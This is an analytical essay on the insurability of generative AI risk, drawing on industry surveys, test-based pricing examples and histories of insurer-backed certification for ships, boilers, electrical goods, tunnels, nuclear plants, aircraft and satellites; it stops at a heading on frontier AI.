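Charging a high price does not make every risk insurable. Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks* set out criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association's report *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies nine of them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Assessment of generative AI |
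|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | Faulty code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | Fines and reputational damage could be large |
| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
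| Information | Knowledge not too far short of the customer's | Insurers struggle to check the system and its safeguards |
| Premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Smaller businesses may find it too high |
| Limits | Enough cover to be useful to the customer | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content raises ethical objections |
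| Law | Cover that is legal and possible to define | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

The first five criteria are actuarial, the next two concern the market, and the last two concern society. The report grades each as a minimal challenge, some challenge or a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. All the major challenges are actuarial. Jia and colleagues single out three in their summary of the research: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap.

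Generative AI's most serious insurability problems are actuarial, but the full report also describes it as much less insurable than traditional AI, especially on the market and social criteria. These findings can both be true, because the second compares generative AI with traditional AI rather than ranking generative AI's own problems. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their grades are subjective and open to debate. Writers also count the criteria differently. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight and compresses them into six.

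Of the three main problems, a certificate would help most with the information gap. Jia and colleagues list third-party certification, audits and limits on how customers use the system among the terms that insurers could require. A certificate could also reduce the average loss if the standard required, say, human approval for large payments. It would do less to limit the maximum loss, because a flaw that the testers missed could still affect thousands of certified customers.

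The certificates insurers need do not seem to exist yet. In a contribution to the report, Tomo Asaka of Tokio Marine, a Japanese insurer, writes that AI itself has no established certification system. He adds that insurers can often assess a company's cyber risk from public data, whereas most information about AI stays inside the company that uses it.

The Geneva Association also commissioned a survey of 600 people who make or influence decisions about business insurance in six countries. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. The association's report calls this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advises caution in interpreting it. Insurers also have an interest in finding strong demand for a new product.

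Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were keener than others to buy insurance, which is a more useful result for pricing. This is consistent with adverse selection, although a bad experience might also have made a careful company more cautious. Eling, Jia and Wang add in *Insights*, an article for actuaries, that many of the decision-makers felt ill-equipped to judge their own exposure. Even honest customers may therefore be unable to give an insurer the facts it needs. Independent testing would produce information that neither side had.

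### What underwriters at Lloyd's expected

In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association tried to make up for the lack of claims data by asking its members for their opinions. It received 144 responses, 94 percent of them from underwriters. Members could choose from 65 loss scenarios, including a satellite collision that an AI system failed to prevent, a healthcare avatar that did not remind a patient to take medication, and solar panels that a faulty weather system tilted the wrong way.

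The association published results for the four scenarios that attracted the most responses. It scored each one out of five for plausibility and out of five for the size of the possible loss, then multiplied the two scores. Wrong professional advice from an AI system scored highest, at 10.72 out of 25 (the commentary gives 10.37). A computer failure that interrupted a customer's business scored 9.82, an injury to a passenger in a self-driving car 8.19, and a recall of products that AI had designed or made 4.57.

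These scores cannot produce a price, although multiplying plausibility by size resembles multiplying frequency by severity. A loss that scores four for plausibility is not necessarily twice as likely as one that scores two. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the scores do not show. For the computer failure, more than a third expected a loss of up to 15 percent of the policy limit, while a quarter thought it might reach the full limit.

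The samples were small. The association required at least six responses to report a scenario, and none received more than 19. The percentages for the computer failure imply that eight people answered. If so, the quarter who feared a full-limit loss were two underwriters.

Many respondents found the questions difficult. Underwriters often did not know whether a customer used AI, because they collected little information about it when they sold the policy, and they had few claims to learn from. Even so, they were fairly confident in their customers. In 45 percent of responses across all the scenarios, respondents said that existing safety procedures reduced the risk to an acceptable level in most cases. In another 37 percent, they said the procedures were adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and in 18 percent they called them inadequate.

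Trout and colleagues think this confidence is misplaced. They compare the 45 percent with a separate survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is loose, since a company could manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature system for agents. But underwriters who cannot tell whether a customer uses AI will struggle to judge how safely it does so. If they are too optimistic, they will charge too little, and an AI company will see no reason to pay for a certificate to reassure them.

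### Test scores in place of claims

An insurer could test the product and count its failures instead of waiting for accidents. Trout and colleagues call the scores from such tests "quasi-actuarial data" and recommend using them as an input to pricing. They compare this to the practice in cyber insurance of hiring friendly hackers to attack a customer's network. They would also adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, and ask the companies that supply the underlying models to help track a customer's usage. AIUC, the lead author's employer, has a commercial interest in the idea.

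Suppose an AI agent handles 200,000 refund requests a year. In a test on realistic requests, it makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000, which implies 200 serious mistakes a year. If one mistake in 100 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $20,000, the expected loss is $40,000 a year:

200,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $40,000

The customer's records supply the first number, and the test supplies only the second. The underwriter still has to estimate how many mistakes staff will catch, how many of the people harmed will sue, and how much they will win. A test can make the price considerably more accurate, but it replaces only some of the missing claims data.

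Munich Re already prices some AI insurance this way. Its aiSure policies, a business Leung and colleagues date to 2018, use a model's error rate as an input to the price after experts have examined the model. Some of these policies cover the customer's own financial losses when a model fails, even if nobody brings a legal claim, so the test measures something very close to the event that triggers payment. Liability cover is harder to price from test scores because lawyers, courts and the victim's circumstances all affect whether an error becomes a claim.

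Testing is also much better at measuring common, cheap mistakes than rare, expensive ones. An agent that passes 1,000 tests without a serious failure could still fail as often as three times in every 1,000 tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. That might be good enough for handling refunds, but the tests provide little evidence about a failure that happens once in ten million tasks and costs $50 million.

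Test scores help an insurer only if they separate safer products from riskier ones. If nearly every product scores 98 percent on a benchmark, the benchmark no longer does this. An insurer may also have to rely on a developer's own results because the developer has restricted access to a powerful model. In both cases the insurer has a score to use in its pricing formula, but it is still mostly charging for uncertainty. New tests and access for independent evaluators would help.

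### What a certificate could be worth

Suppose a company sells an AI product that would produce an average claim of $10 million if it failed. The insurer knows little about the product and puts the annual chance of a claim between 0.5 and 8 percent. The expected annual loss is therefore between $50,000 and $800,000, and a cautious insurer prices the policy at the top of that range.

An independent body then tests and certifies the product. The insurer trusts the certifier and narrows its range to between 1 and 3 percent. Its cautious estimate of the expected loss falls to $300,000, so the certificate is worth up to $500,000 a year to the company, before expenses and the cost of capital. All these figures are invented.

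Most of the saving depends on how cautious the insurer was to begin with. If it priced at the middle of each range, the expected loss would fall from $425,000 to $200,000, and the certificate would save $225,000. If its best estimate was already 2 percent and it added nothing for uncertainty, the certificate would save nothing. The 1993 survey suggests a saving between these extremes. Underwriters added about 95 percent of the expected loss for the leaking tank when the probability was ambiguous. The same surcharge on an expected loss of $200,000 would be $190,000. A surcharge for a leaking tank is only a rough guide to one for AI, but it suggests that the certificate could save a substantial sum even if the insurer does not assume the worst.

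The company would receive the whole saving only if insurers competed for its business. Testing might also show that the chance of a claim was between 6 and 8 percent, in which case an insurer that priced at the middle of the range would raise its estimate from $425,000 to $700,000. A company that suspected it would get such a result would prefer not to take the test. But once most safe products had certificates, an insurer could reasonably assume that an uncertified product was worse than average and charge more for it.

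Low limits make the certificate much less valuable. If the policy paid at most $1 million, the certificate would lower the cautious expected loss from $80,000 to $30,000, saving the company at most $50,000 a year. Thorough testing of a frontier model could easily cost more than that. Insurers keep limits low because they know little about AI, but at those limits few companies could justify paying for the tests that would give insurers more information.

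## How did insurers come to certify ships, boilers and electrical goods?

An underwriter who covers a small share of one risk can rarely afford to inspect it thoroughly. Marine and fire insurers therefore shared the cost of a common inspector, and boiler insurers made inspection part of what they sold. Records clearly show that insurers helped to create inspection systems, some of which governments later wrote into law. The evidence that those systems prevented accidents is much weaker, though advocates of certifying AI often cite these cases as proof that insurers make new technology safer.

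### The ship register

An 18th-century underwriter at Lloyd's paid with his own money if a ship he had insured sank. The shipowner knew far more than he did about the condition of the ship's timbers and rigging. The underwriter could inspect the ship at the dock or rely on what other people told him.

In 1760 customers of Lloyd's Coffee House formed a society to collect information about ships, and in 1764 it published its first register. According to the University of Oxford's historical case study *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*, the register recorded each ship's timber, where it was built and its repairs. Surveyors graded the hull with a letter and the equipment with a number, so the best ships were "A1". Underwriters used the grades to set premiums.

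The register is now separate from Lloyd's of London, but in the 1790s underwriters held almost all of the 11 seats on its committee. Subscribers who showed the book to outsiders had to pay a fine. The two bodies had separate premises by then. According to Lloyd's Register, the underwriters moved to the Royal Exchange in 1774 and the register left the coffee house in 1786.

Shipowners resented the underwriters' control, and had good reason to after 1797, when the committee let ships built in London keep the top grade for thirteen years but identical ships from other British ports for only eight. Shipowners and their allies started a rival register in 1799. Each side attacked the other's grades, and subscribers lost confidence in both. By 1833 the underwriters' register had 163 subscribers, the shipowners' had 75, and both were short of money.

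The underwriters' and shipowners' registers merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register, under a committee of eight underwriters, eight shipowners and eight merchants. The new book attracted 721 subscribers in its first year. The underwriters favoured London shipyards even though they stood to lose money from bad grades, which suggests that insurers' control of a certifier is not enough to make it accurate.

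Lloyd's Register then tried to make its surveyors harder to bribe. It paid surveyors in the ports £150 to £200 a year on average, when skilled workers in the city earned about £50. It barred surveyors from investing in ships they inspected and moved them often to keep them from growing too close to local shipbuilders.

The society also began to publish rules for building ships. Ships that followed them needed fewer inspections and cost less to insure. It marked others as "experimental" in its register, which made insurers nervous. The society was slow to accept new materials. It refused to class a steel ship in 1863 and began classing steel ships four years later. It moved faster with diesel engines, publishing rules in 1914, when only 47 diesel ships existed or were under construction.

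Parliament turned some of these rules into law. In 1862 Lloyd's Register decided that ships' cables must pass a test, and two years later the government made testing compulsory. Less scrupulous testing firms soon appeared, so in 1871 the government asked the society to do all the testing. The society also required ships to float with at least three inches of hull above the water for every foot of depth in the hold. When a steamer lost its classification in 1878, its owners sued, but the court sided with the society. Parliament made a version of the rule compulsory in 1890.

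By 1888 Lloyd's Register classed 58 percent of the world's shipping capacity. The society's growth shows that insurers, merchants and governments trusted it, but this is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in losses would be. The Oxford study doesn't estimate how many wrecks the society's work prevented.

### How marine policies use a ship's class

Several organisations called classification societies now do this work. They survey ships during construction and at regular intervals afterwards, with the most thorough survey normally every five years. A ship that meets a society's rules is "in class". IACS (2022), the international association of the leading societies, estimates that its members class more than 90 percent of the commercial tonnage in international trade.

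A ship's class affects the price of insuring its cargo. Suppose a coffee importer has a policy that covers all her shipments at an agreed rate. The International Underwriting Association's *Institute Classification Clause* (2001) applies that rate only if the ship is classed by an IACS society, with an exception for some coastal trade. If her beans travel on another ship, she must tell the underwriters promptly and agree new terms. If the ship sinks before they agree, she may still collect, but only if she could have bought the cover on reasonable commercial terms. She also pays extra for older ships, generally bulk carriers over 10 years old and other vessels over 15, unless they work a regular route.

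Class is usually a condition of insuring the ship itself. *The Institute Time Clauses-Hulls 1/11/95* (Allen, 1995) explained that the standard London wording required the owner to keep the ship in class with a society the underwriters accepted, and to carry out on time any repairs the society required for seaworthiness. Otherwise, the underwriters were free of liability from the date of the breach or, if the ship was at sea, from its arrival at the next port. They could also examine the society's records. The related termination clause, as copied in Cefor's *Clause 4*, ends cover automatically if the ship changes society, unless the underwriters agree otherwise in writing.

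In *Al Buhaira National Insurance Company v Horizon Energy LLC* (2024), Dubai's DIFC Courts applied English insurance law to such a condition. The owners had told the insurer that their ship, the Beta, was in class with the French society Bureau Veritas. They later claimed that the ship had disappeared and turned up in the service of the Iranian navy. They did not defend the case or produce a certificate, and the judge inferred that none existed. He declared that the insurer could avoid both its policies on the ship.

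Underwriters have had trouble imposing stricter conditions. In 1994 the London market circulated draft clauses that would have denied most shipowners cover for their crews' negligence. Brokers said nobody would buy such a policy, and underwriters, already facing falling prices, withdrew the clauses. Shipowners' groups threatened to insure elsewhere because of the replacement clauses. The duty to keep a ship in class survived, probably because, as Allen noted, most policies had contained it for years.

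### Shipowners choose and pay the inspector

Readers paid for the first ship registers. Today shipowners typically pay the classification societies, according to ITIC (2024), which insures those societies. A society that demands expensive repairs may therefore lose a shipowner's business to one that does not.

The OECD's *Competitive Advantages Obtained by Some Shipowners as a Result of Non-Observance* (1996) reported that the societies had little power. They could not board a ship without the owner's permission, and they had to survey only the parts they were asked to. Owners had reasons to hide defects. By the OECD's figures, the owner of an old bulk carrier could save about $500 a day by running it below the minimum standard. If port inspectors detained the ship, the delay might cost $16,000, about a month's savings.

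Allen quoted a judge in a 1978 case, who concluded that shipowners "do not go out of their way" to point out to surveyors defects they do not intend to repair. Allen also listed complacent classification societies, very low premiums, poor ships and second-rate managers among the causes of marine insurers' heavy losses in the late 1980s. With so many causes, it is hard to say what share of the losses better surveys would have prevented.

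The tanker Erika, which broke up off Brittany in December 1999, had moved from Bureau Veritas to an Italian classification society, RINA. A tanker broker quoted in Marine Link's *Insurers Should Control Ship Classification System* (2000) complained that owners could press societies for "flexible" treatment in return for keeping their business. He also said the societies had failed to make sure owners finished required repairs before switching. He wanted insurers to appoint the inspectors because insurers pay the claims.

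The societies and governments tightened the system without insurers taking it over. By 1996 the members of IACS had agreed not to accept a ship from another member until the ship's owner had completed all overdue surveys and repairs. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) is a later version of those rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) requires the societies it recognises to exchange information about ships that change class. The European Commission must assess each of these societies at least every two years. It can fine a society up to 5 percent of its average turnover from the regulated work, or withdraw its recognition.

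Insurers also started to check ships themselves. The OECD reported that they had lost confidence in the bodies responsible for policing ships, and that the mutual insurers covering shipowners' liabilities were sending their own inspectors. An AI insurer that accepted certificates might likewise need staff who could retest some products.

Class has other limits. IACS points out that a society does not control how owners crew, operate and maintain a ship between surveys. The OECD attributed about 80 percent of shipping accidents to human error, which a survey of the hull and engines would often miss. Insurance can even help bad operators stay in business. A 2001 study, cited in a later OECD paper, concluded that the insurance market in effect gave them a safety net. The Independent reported that the chairman of the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' body, once urged insurers to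 turn away every substandard ship, which suggests that the class condition had not kept all such ships out.

### Boilers

In the 1850s, a steam boiler exploded in the United States about once every four days, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. In 1865, an explosion aboard the Mississippi steamer Sultana killed more than 1,800 people. Factory owners often regarded the explosions as acts of God and paid for their own ruined buildings, while their workers had little protection. HSB, which still insures boilers and now belongs to Munich Re, is telling its own founding story and has an obvious interest in making it compelling.

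Boiler inspection came before boiler insurance. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916, traces boiler insurance to a disastrous explosion in England in 1854. The following year, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but did not pay for losses. In 1859 a company began selling inspection and insurance together. Weil writes that insurers built the inspection regimes for boilers, which leaves out the Manchester association.

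The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination of boiler inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866. Its founders had debated the idea in a local science club. According to the company, they reasoned that insurance would give factory owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected and guarantee a good inspection. The company would have to pay if its inspector missed a crack and the boiler exploded.

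A factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay a premium of $40 a year. By Fitch's time, insurers spent about half their premiums on inspection. Their inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates, leaking tubes and faulty valves. Fitch's table for 1915 lists 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous. Inspectors found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

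Some of those defects would surely have caused explosions. Fitch also wrote that inspection reduced insurers' losses relative to their premiums, but he did not compare inspected boilers with similar uninspected ones, and owners who paid for inspections may have been more careful to begin with. The early company reports also lack such a comparison. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed one from 1869, in which only one of the 2,500 boilers in the company's care had suffered slight damage that month.

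Fitch also reported that railways mostly did not insure their locomotives' boilers, which exploded often. A few years before he wrote, a federal agency began requiring its approval for the boilers' design, construction and inspection. He reported that explosions seemed to have fallen noticeably in the most recent year or two. The record is short, but it suggests that government oversight could achieve a similar result without insurance.

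In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The state passed a law in 1907 that led to detailed boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a model code in 1915, which states and cities gradually adopted. Many states let insurers' licensed inspectors carry out the required inspections, so insurers kept their role after the rules became law.

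HSB's *The Company* claims that the insurer's "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. HSB had plenty of experience to offer, but manufacturers, engineers and boiler users also shaped the national code. Boiler explosions later became rare, though it is hard to divide the credit among inspection, legal codes, better steel and the electric motors that replaced many steam engines.

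### Electrical goods

In the 1880s and 1890s, electric lighting became a new source of fire insurance claims because poorly insulated wires overheated inside walls and started fires. Local insurers' associations wrote wiring rules, but these differed from place to place, and inspectors could not easily tell whether a new kind of switch or cable was safe.

William Merrill, an electrical engineer, came to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair. The next year, with money from fire insurers, he opened a small testing laboratory called the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901. Merrill's staff tested samples for fire and shock hazards and published lists of the products that passed. They later added a label for approved goods and visited factories to check that the products on sale still matched the samples.

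The lists saved each insurer from running its own tests. An insurer's inspector who found unapproved equipment in a building could ask the owner to replace it, charge a higher premium or advise against covering the building. This could affect a manufacturer's sales even if the manufacturer bought no insurance, because its customers did. An AI certificate could work the same way if insurers required it of deployers, who would then demand it from developers.

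Manufacturers paid fees for testing from early on, and by the late 1910s these fees had replaced the insurers' subsidies. Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to the underwriters who paid for its mistakes. That is plausible, but the insurers were not its only source of money for much of that time. He thinks the system still works now that manufacturers pay, because people who buy electrical products are usually the ones a faulty product would hurt, and so they want serious tests. But a landlord's bad wiring can kill his tenants and burn down the house next door, so legal requirements must also help.

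Insurers played a large part in writing those requirements. In 1895 a group of them met in Boston to discuss fire sprinklers, because plumbers in the area faced nine different standards for pipe size and sprinkler spacing. Their talks led to the founding of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) in 1896. Its first members came mainly from the insurance industry, and it later admitted manufacturers, engineers and fire officials.

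Insurers, engineers and electrical companies also agreed on a single National Electrical Code, first published in 1897. The NFPA took charge of it in 1911 and still revises it every three years. The NFPA cannot punish anyone who ignores the code, but a state or city can make it binding by passing a law that requires new wiring to comply. Public inspectors then enforce it, commonly relying on a listing from UL or a rival laboratory to judge whether equipment is acceptable. Electricians may therefore have to follow rules that began with insurers even in uninsured buildings.

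Trout and colleagues cite UL as proof that insurers can coordinate to manage a new hazard, and UL's history supports that claim. It is much harder to say how many fires UL prevented, because electrical products were improving and cities were adopting building codes and paying for better fire brigades while UL grew.

### What the three industries had in common

The products were fairly stable. A boiler changed little in the months after it passed inspection, apart from some rust. Ship designs changed over decades, which gave Lloyd's Register time to see which methods worked before it wrote rules about them. By contrast, a developer can change an AI model overnight, and the customer may not notice.

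Losses were also frequent and easy to recognise, so insurers could learn from wrecks, explosions and fires which defects mattered, and correct their rules when an approved design failed. AI agents may make plenty of small errors, but insurers will not learn much about rare disasters from studying them.

Inspectors could examine the hazard directly by tapping a ship's timbers, measuring a boiler plate's thickness or overloading a cable until it melted. Software testers can run experiments too, but an AI model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested.

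Insurers lost money when inspectors were wrong, so they had a reason to pay for competent inspection. Advocates of AI insurance want to copy this incentive more than any other feature. It worked best at Hartford Steam Boiler, which both employed the inspectors and paid for the damage when boilers exploded. It was a weaker safeguard in shipping, where underwriters first favoured London's shipyards and later relied for years on classification societies that shipowners chose and paid.

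These systems developed at very different speeds. Lloyd's Register took 74 years to settle its governance, and the engineers' model code came almost half a century after Hartford Steam Boiler was founded. The first National Electrical Code appeared only three years after Merrill opened his laboratory, helped by rules local insurers had already written.

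## When have insurers refused cover without proof of safety?

British insurers and tunnel builders produced a joint safety code between October 2001 and September 2003. They had reason to hurry because some insurers had stopped covering tunnels and others were threatening to. This is probably the closest modern precedent for the AI proposal, since competing insurers backed one standard and told an industry that its cover depended on it. Insuring shipyards, nuclear power stations, aircraft and satellites provides looser precedents.

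### Why insurers turned against tunnels

In October 1994, three tunnels collapsed at Heathrow Airport during construction of a rail link to London. Nobody died, but the recovery took nearly two years and cost about £150 million, almost three times the original contract, according to *Statistical interpretation of tunnel project characteristics and their influence on technical risks* (Paraskevopoulou, Spyridis and colleagues, 2023). Wong, an underwriter at Swiss Re, later recalled that insurers faced more than $100 million in claims. Britain's safety regulator found errors at every stage of the project.

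More collapses followed elsewhere. In July 2002 Duncan Southcott, who led the insurers' working group, told tunnel engineers at a meeting reported by Tunnels & Tunnelling that underwriters of engineering projects aimed to pay out about 60 percent of their premiums in claims but were paying more than 110 percent. He put the figure for tunnels at well over 500 percent, though he said it was hard to calculate because a tunnel is often only one part of a larger insured project.

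*Risk Management in Canadian Tunnelling Projects* (Teres Flores, 2006) describes Swiss Re's study of 300 cases in soft ground between 1986 and 2001. Claims came to 160 percent of premiums, compared with 81 percent in the years up to 1992. Most of the losses were fairly small, so insurers could learn from many ordinary failures as well as a few disasters.

Insurers were partly to blame for the rise, which Swiss Re's underwriters attributed to falling premiums and their own willingness to accept more risk. Southcott admitted that insurers had offered too much cover and not insisted on consistent risk management. Insurers also suspected moral hazard. TunnelTalk's *Adding the insurance payout consequence* records the complaint that the industry treated insurance as the "cheapest risk management tool".

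AXA stopped insuring tunnels in Britain, and Royal & Sun Alliance stopped insuring them overseas. The attacks of September 2001 had also cost insurers tens of billions of dollars, which made many kinds of insurance scarcer. The remaining insurers could have raised their prices, but Southcott feared that this would make tunnels too expensive to build. The Association of British Insurers instead approached the British Tunnelling Society, an engineers' body, about writing a code. The association warned that it could not promise cover unless the industry changed how it managed risk, Tunnels & Tunnelling reported when the code came out.

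### What the code required

The main tool in the Joint Code of Practice is the risk register, a list of what could go wrong, how the project will prevent it and who is responsible. Suppose a metro tunnel will pass under a row of old houses, and engineers fear that the wet ground will sink. The register would describe the danger, estimate its likelihood and cost, and name the firm responsible for strengthening the ground. The designers would pass the register to the builders, who would update it as they dug. The project would have to reduce the risk until it was "as low as reasonably practicable", and could not count its insurance as a precaution.

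The code also placed duties on the client who commissioned the tunnel. According to an analysis by World Construction Network, clients had to have the necessary technical skills or appoint someone who did. They also needed enough time and money to investigate the ground before hiring a builder. Designers had to make failure from any foreseeable cause extremely unlikely, and to consider rare events that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might exclude. If a change to the design or working method increased the risk, the project team had to tell its insurers immediately. An AI insurer could apply this reporting rule to developers who update a model after certification.

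Most of these duties concern how a project manages risk, and few set a measurable limit. At the 2002 meeting, an academic from Imperial College London objected that two risk assessments could look equivalent but describe very different levels of danger. Bill Grose, head of tunnelling at the engineering firm Arup, supported the code but thought the draft would not have prevented the recent collapses. He later co-chaired the group that wrote the 2023 edition.

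### The power to suspend cover

Insurance would not be available for British tunnel works above £1 million if the project ignored the code of practice for risk management of tunnel works, World Construction Network reported. Teres Flores writes that the code let insurers audit a project and suspend its cover if it did not comply. A breach could also lead to cancellation, according to Tunnelbuilder's *Code of Practice for Risk Management of Tunnel Works* (2003).

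Builders worried about how insurers would use this power. Peter South, a director at the construction company Amec, feared that insurers would wait for an accident and then search the records for a breach. He wanted them to audit the work as it went along, so that both sides would know their position. Guy Lance of the engineering firm WS Atkins pointed out that a builder could lose its cover because of a poor ground survey carried out before it joined the project. A business that deploys AI could likewise lose its cover if the AI's developer broke a certificate's terms without telling it.

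Southcott replied that the condition would generally apply only once digging began, and that insurers would honour claims that did not result from a breach. But when a consultant to an insurance broker asked whether insurers had agreed to cover every project that complied, Southcott said none of them was obliged to. A tunnel owner could therefore pay for all the required precautions and still fail to get insurance.

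How strict the code is in practice depends on the policy. According to the 2023 edition of ITA's *A code of practice for risk management in tunnel works*, the code is not legally binding by itself but may become so if a policy or construction contract refers to it, and insurers "may" require compliance before they provide cover. In *Construction risks*, a lawyer's guide to tunnel policies, Ali (2019) recommends making compliance a condition precedent to liability, so the insurer owes nothing unless the policyholder has complied. Since 2016, however, English law has generally prevented insurers from relying on a breach of such a term if the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely.

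### Whether insurers kept to it

Builders could not easily avoid the condition. Lenders would not finance an uninsured tunnel, and the reinsurers behind most large policies, including Munich Re, Swiss Re and SCOR, had helped to write the code. An October 2003 editorial in World Construction Network said that if readers did not follow the code, "the insurers won't insure". There seems to be no public count of the projects that insurers turned away.

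Competition among insurers returned within about a decade. Premiums had been falling for years by 2014, but insurers still expected projects to follow the code, according to a later article in World Construction Network. Complex tunnels need many insurers, and the few with the expertise to lead the group set the terms even when a local company issued the policy. Projects that followed best practice could get broader cover, though not necessarily a lower price.

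Swiss Re led a group of 28 insurers that covered Crossrail, the £15 billion railway under London. Swiss Re Corporate Solutions' *Modern tunnelling risk*, a reprinted trade article, reports that Crossrail won nine years of cover at fixed premiums, whatever claims it made. Insurers usually keep the right to reconsider during such a long project. Crossrail was a strong enough customer to get them to give up that right, but they still compared the project with the code before agreeing to cover it.

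The British government required builders to manage risks to health and safety. It did not require the code, which operated alongside those duties. Insurers added a financial penalty to this existing regulation. An official from the safety regulator told the 2002 meeting that he had been trying for ten years to get insurers to take some responsibility for tunnel risk.

### Whether tunnels became safer

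Paraskevopoulou and colleagues examined a database of about 400 tunnel failures and found fewer reported failures after 2006, when an international version of the code appeared, even though tunnelling grew by 5 to 7 percent a year in the most recent decade. They conclude that the code had a clear positive effect. However, their comparison does not separate projects that followed the code from those that did not. Better machines, better ground surveys or less complete reporting of recent accidents could explain some of the change. The main types of failure also stayed the same.

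Other evidence comes mostly from people who helped to write or apply the code. The 2023 edition credits the code with reducing losses "to tolerable levels". In a 2018 survey by the code's sponsors, more than 90 percent of about 100 respondents thought that risk management, along with other measures, had benefited the industry. According to TunnelTalk's *Initial risk insurance Code survey report* (2018), the sponsors' chairman added that building sites needed to manage risks better, not just the paperwork.

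Insurers also reduced what they would pay after a collapse, which could improve their results even if tunnels were no safer. Ali explains a common clause that caps the payment at a percentage of what the damaged section originally cost. If ten metres of tunnel that cost £200,000 to build collapsed, a cap of 180 percent would limit the payment to £360,000. If the repair cost £1 million because the tunnel ran under a busy street, the policyholder would have to pay the other £640,000. Falling insurance losses are therefore weaker evidence that the code made tunnels safer than a fall in collapses would be.

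### Shipyards

Insurers of ships under construction introduced a similar check in 2003. The Joint Hull Committee, which represents marine underwriters at Lloyd's and other London insurers, brought in a standard shipyard survey called JH143 that November. The year before, a fire had badly damaged a large cruise ship at a yard in Nagasaki, Japan, which probably helped persuade underwriters that they needed a standard survey. Wittek (2024) writes in *JH143 Shipyard Risk Assessments* that ABL, a consultancy that sells these surveys, developed JH143 with the committee.

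A JH143 survey assesses the shipyard as well as the ship. Charles Taylor, another firm that sells these surveys, covered nine subjects in its survey of a Chinese yard, including natural hazards, quality control, emergency plans and the management of subcontractors. An AI equivalent would examine how a developer trains, tests and secures its models in general, instead of certifying one product.

Marine Link's *BIG LIFT* (2018), an article by an Allianz specialist, calls the shipyard surveys commonplace and describes them as a tool for evaluating risk, which is less strict than a pass mark. An underwriter given a poor report can ask for improvements, charge more or decline the business, but no published rule appears to make all underwriters respond in the same way. A common survey form still helps them respond consistently, because every insurer on a policy can read the same report. Yards in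 China, South Korea and Japan build most of the world's large ships, so a fairly small number of surveys covers much of the industry. The survey is a private requirement, although governments regulate workplace safety in the yards.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American electricity companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, and then Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL covers damage to a member's own plant and some of the cost of a long shutdown. A separate federal scheme under the Price-Anderson Act covers harm to the public, so NEIL is only an indirect precedent for liability insurance.

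Inspection teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) include staff from other power companies. They grade each plant from 1, the best, to 5. By most accounts, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) requires its policyholders to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO keeps the grades confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much a bad grade raises premiums. NEIL also rarely has reason to refuse cover for lack of membership, because every company that runs an American nuclear power station belongs to INPO.

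NEIL can insist on safety standards because its members own it and have few other places to buy such cover. There are also few operators, and each suffers if another has an accident that turns the public against nuclear power. But the government supports this arrangement through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects every reactor and requires operators to carry about $1 billion of property insurance per site so that they can afford to clean up after an accident.

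INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. The company's top managers left the following year, after INPO sent the company's board a scathing assessment. INPO's criticism seems to have been much more effective once the government had shut the plant.

### Aircraft and satellites

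Underwriters at Lloyd's began insuring aircraft in 1911, when hardly any accident records existed, and pulled back the next year after crashes at a flying display. After the First World War, governments agreed to certify aircraft as airworthy and to license pilots. That gave insurers a standard they did not have to write or enforce themselves.

Aviation policies now commonly require a current airworthiness certificate and restrict who may fly. A flying club's insurer might accept any licensed pilot with 200 flying hours, including 20 in that type of aircraft. If someone with less experience crashes, the insurer may refuse to pay. Insurers have little trouble agreeing to require the certificate because the law already requires it, and they compete on price and extra conditions. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most large passenger jets.

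Satellite insurers started with much less help from the state. In 1965 underwriters at Lloyd's insured Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite, but only against damage before launch. In 1968 they added launch cover for later satellites. Each satellite was valuable enough for them to hire engineers to study it, which partly made up for the lack of data on past losses. Operators now usually brief underwriters on the design, test results and earlier faults, and report important changes before launch. An underwriter who distrusts a component can exclude it from the cover or decline to insure the satellite.

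The United States requires launch companies to cover damage to other people, up to a set amount, but does not make owners insure their own satellites. SpaceX reportedly leaves its Starlink satellites uninsured because it has thousands of fairly cheap ones and can afford to lose a few. Underwriters therefore have no say in how it builds them, even if they all agree with each other.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

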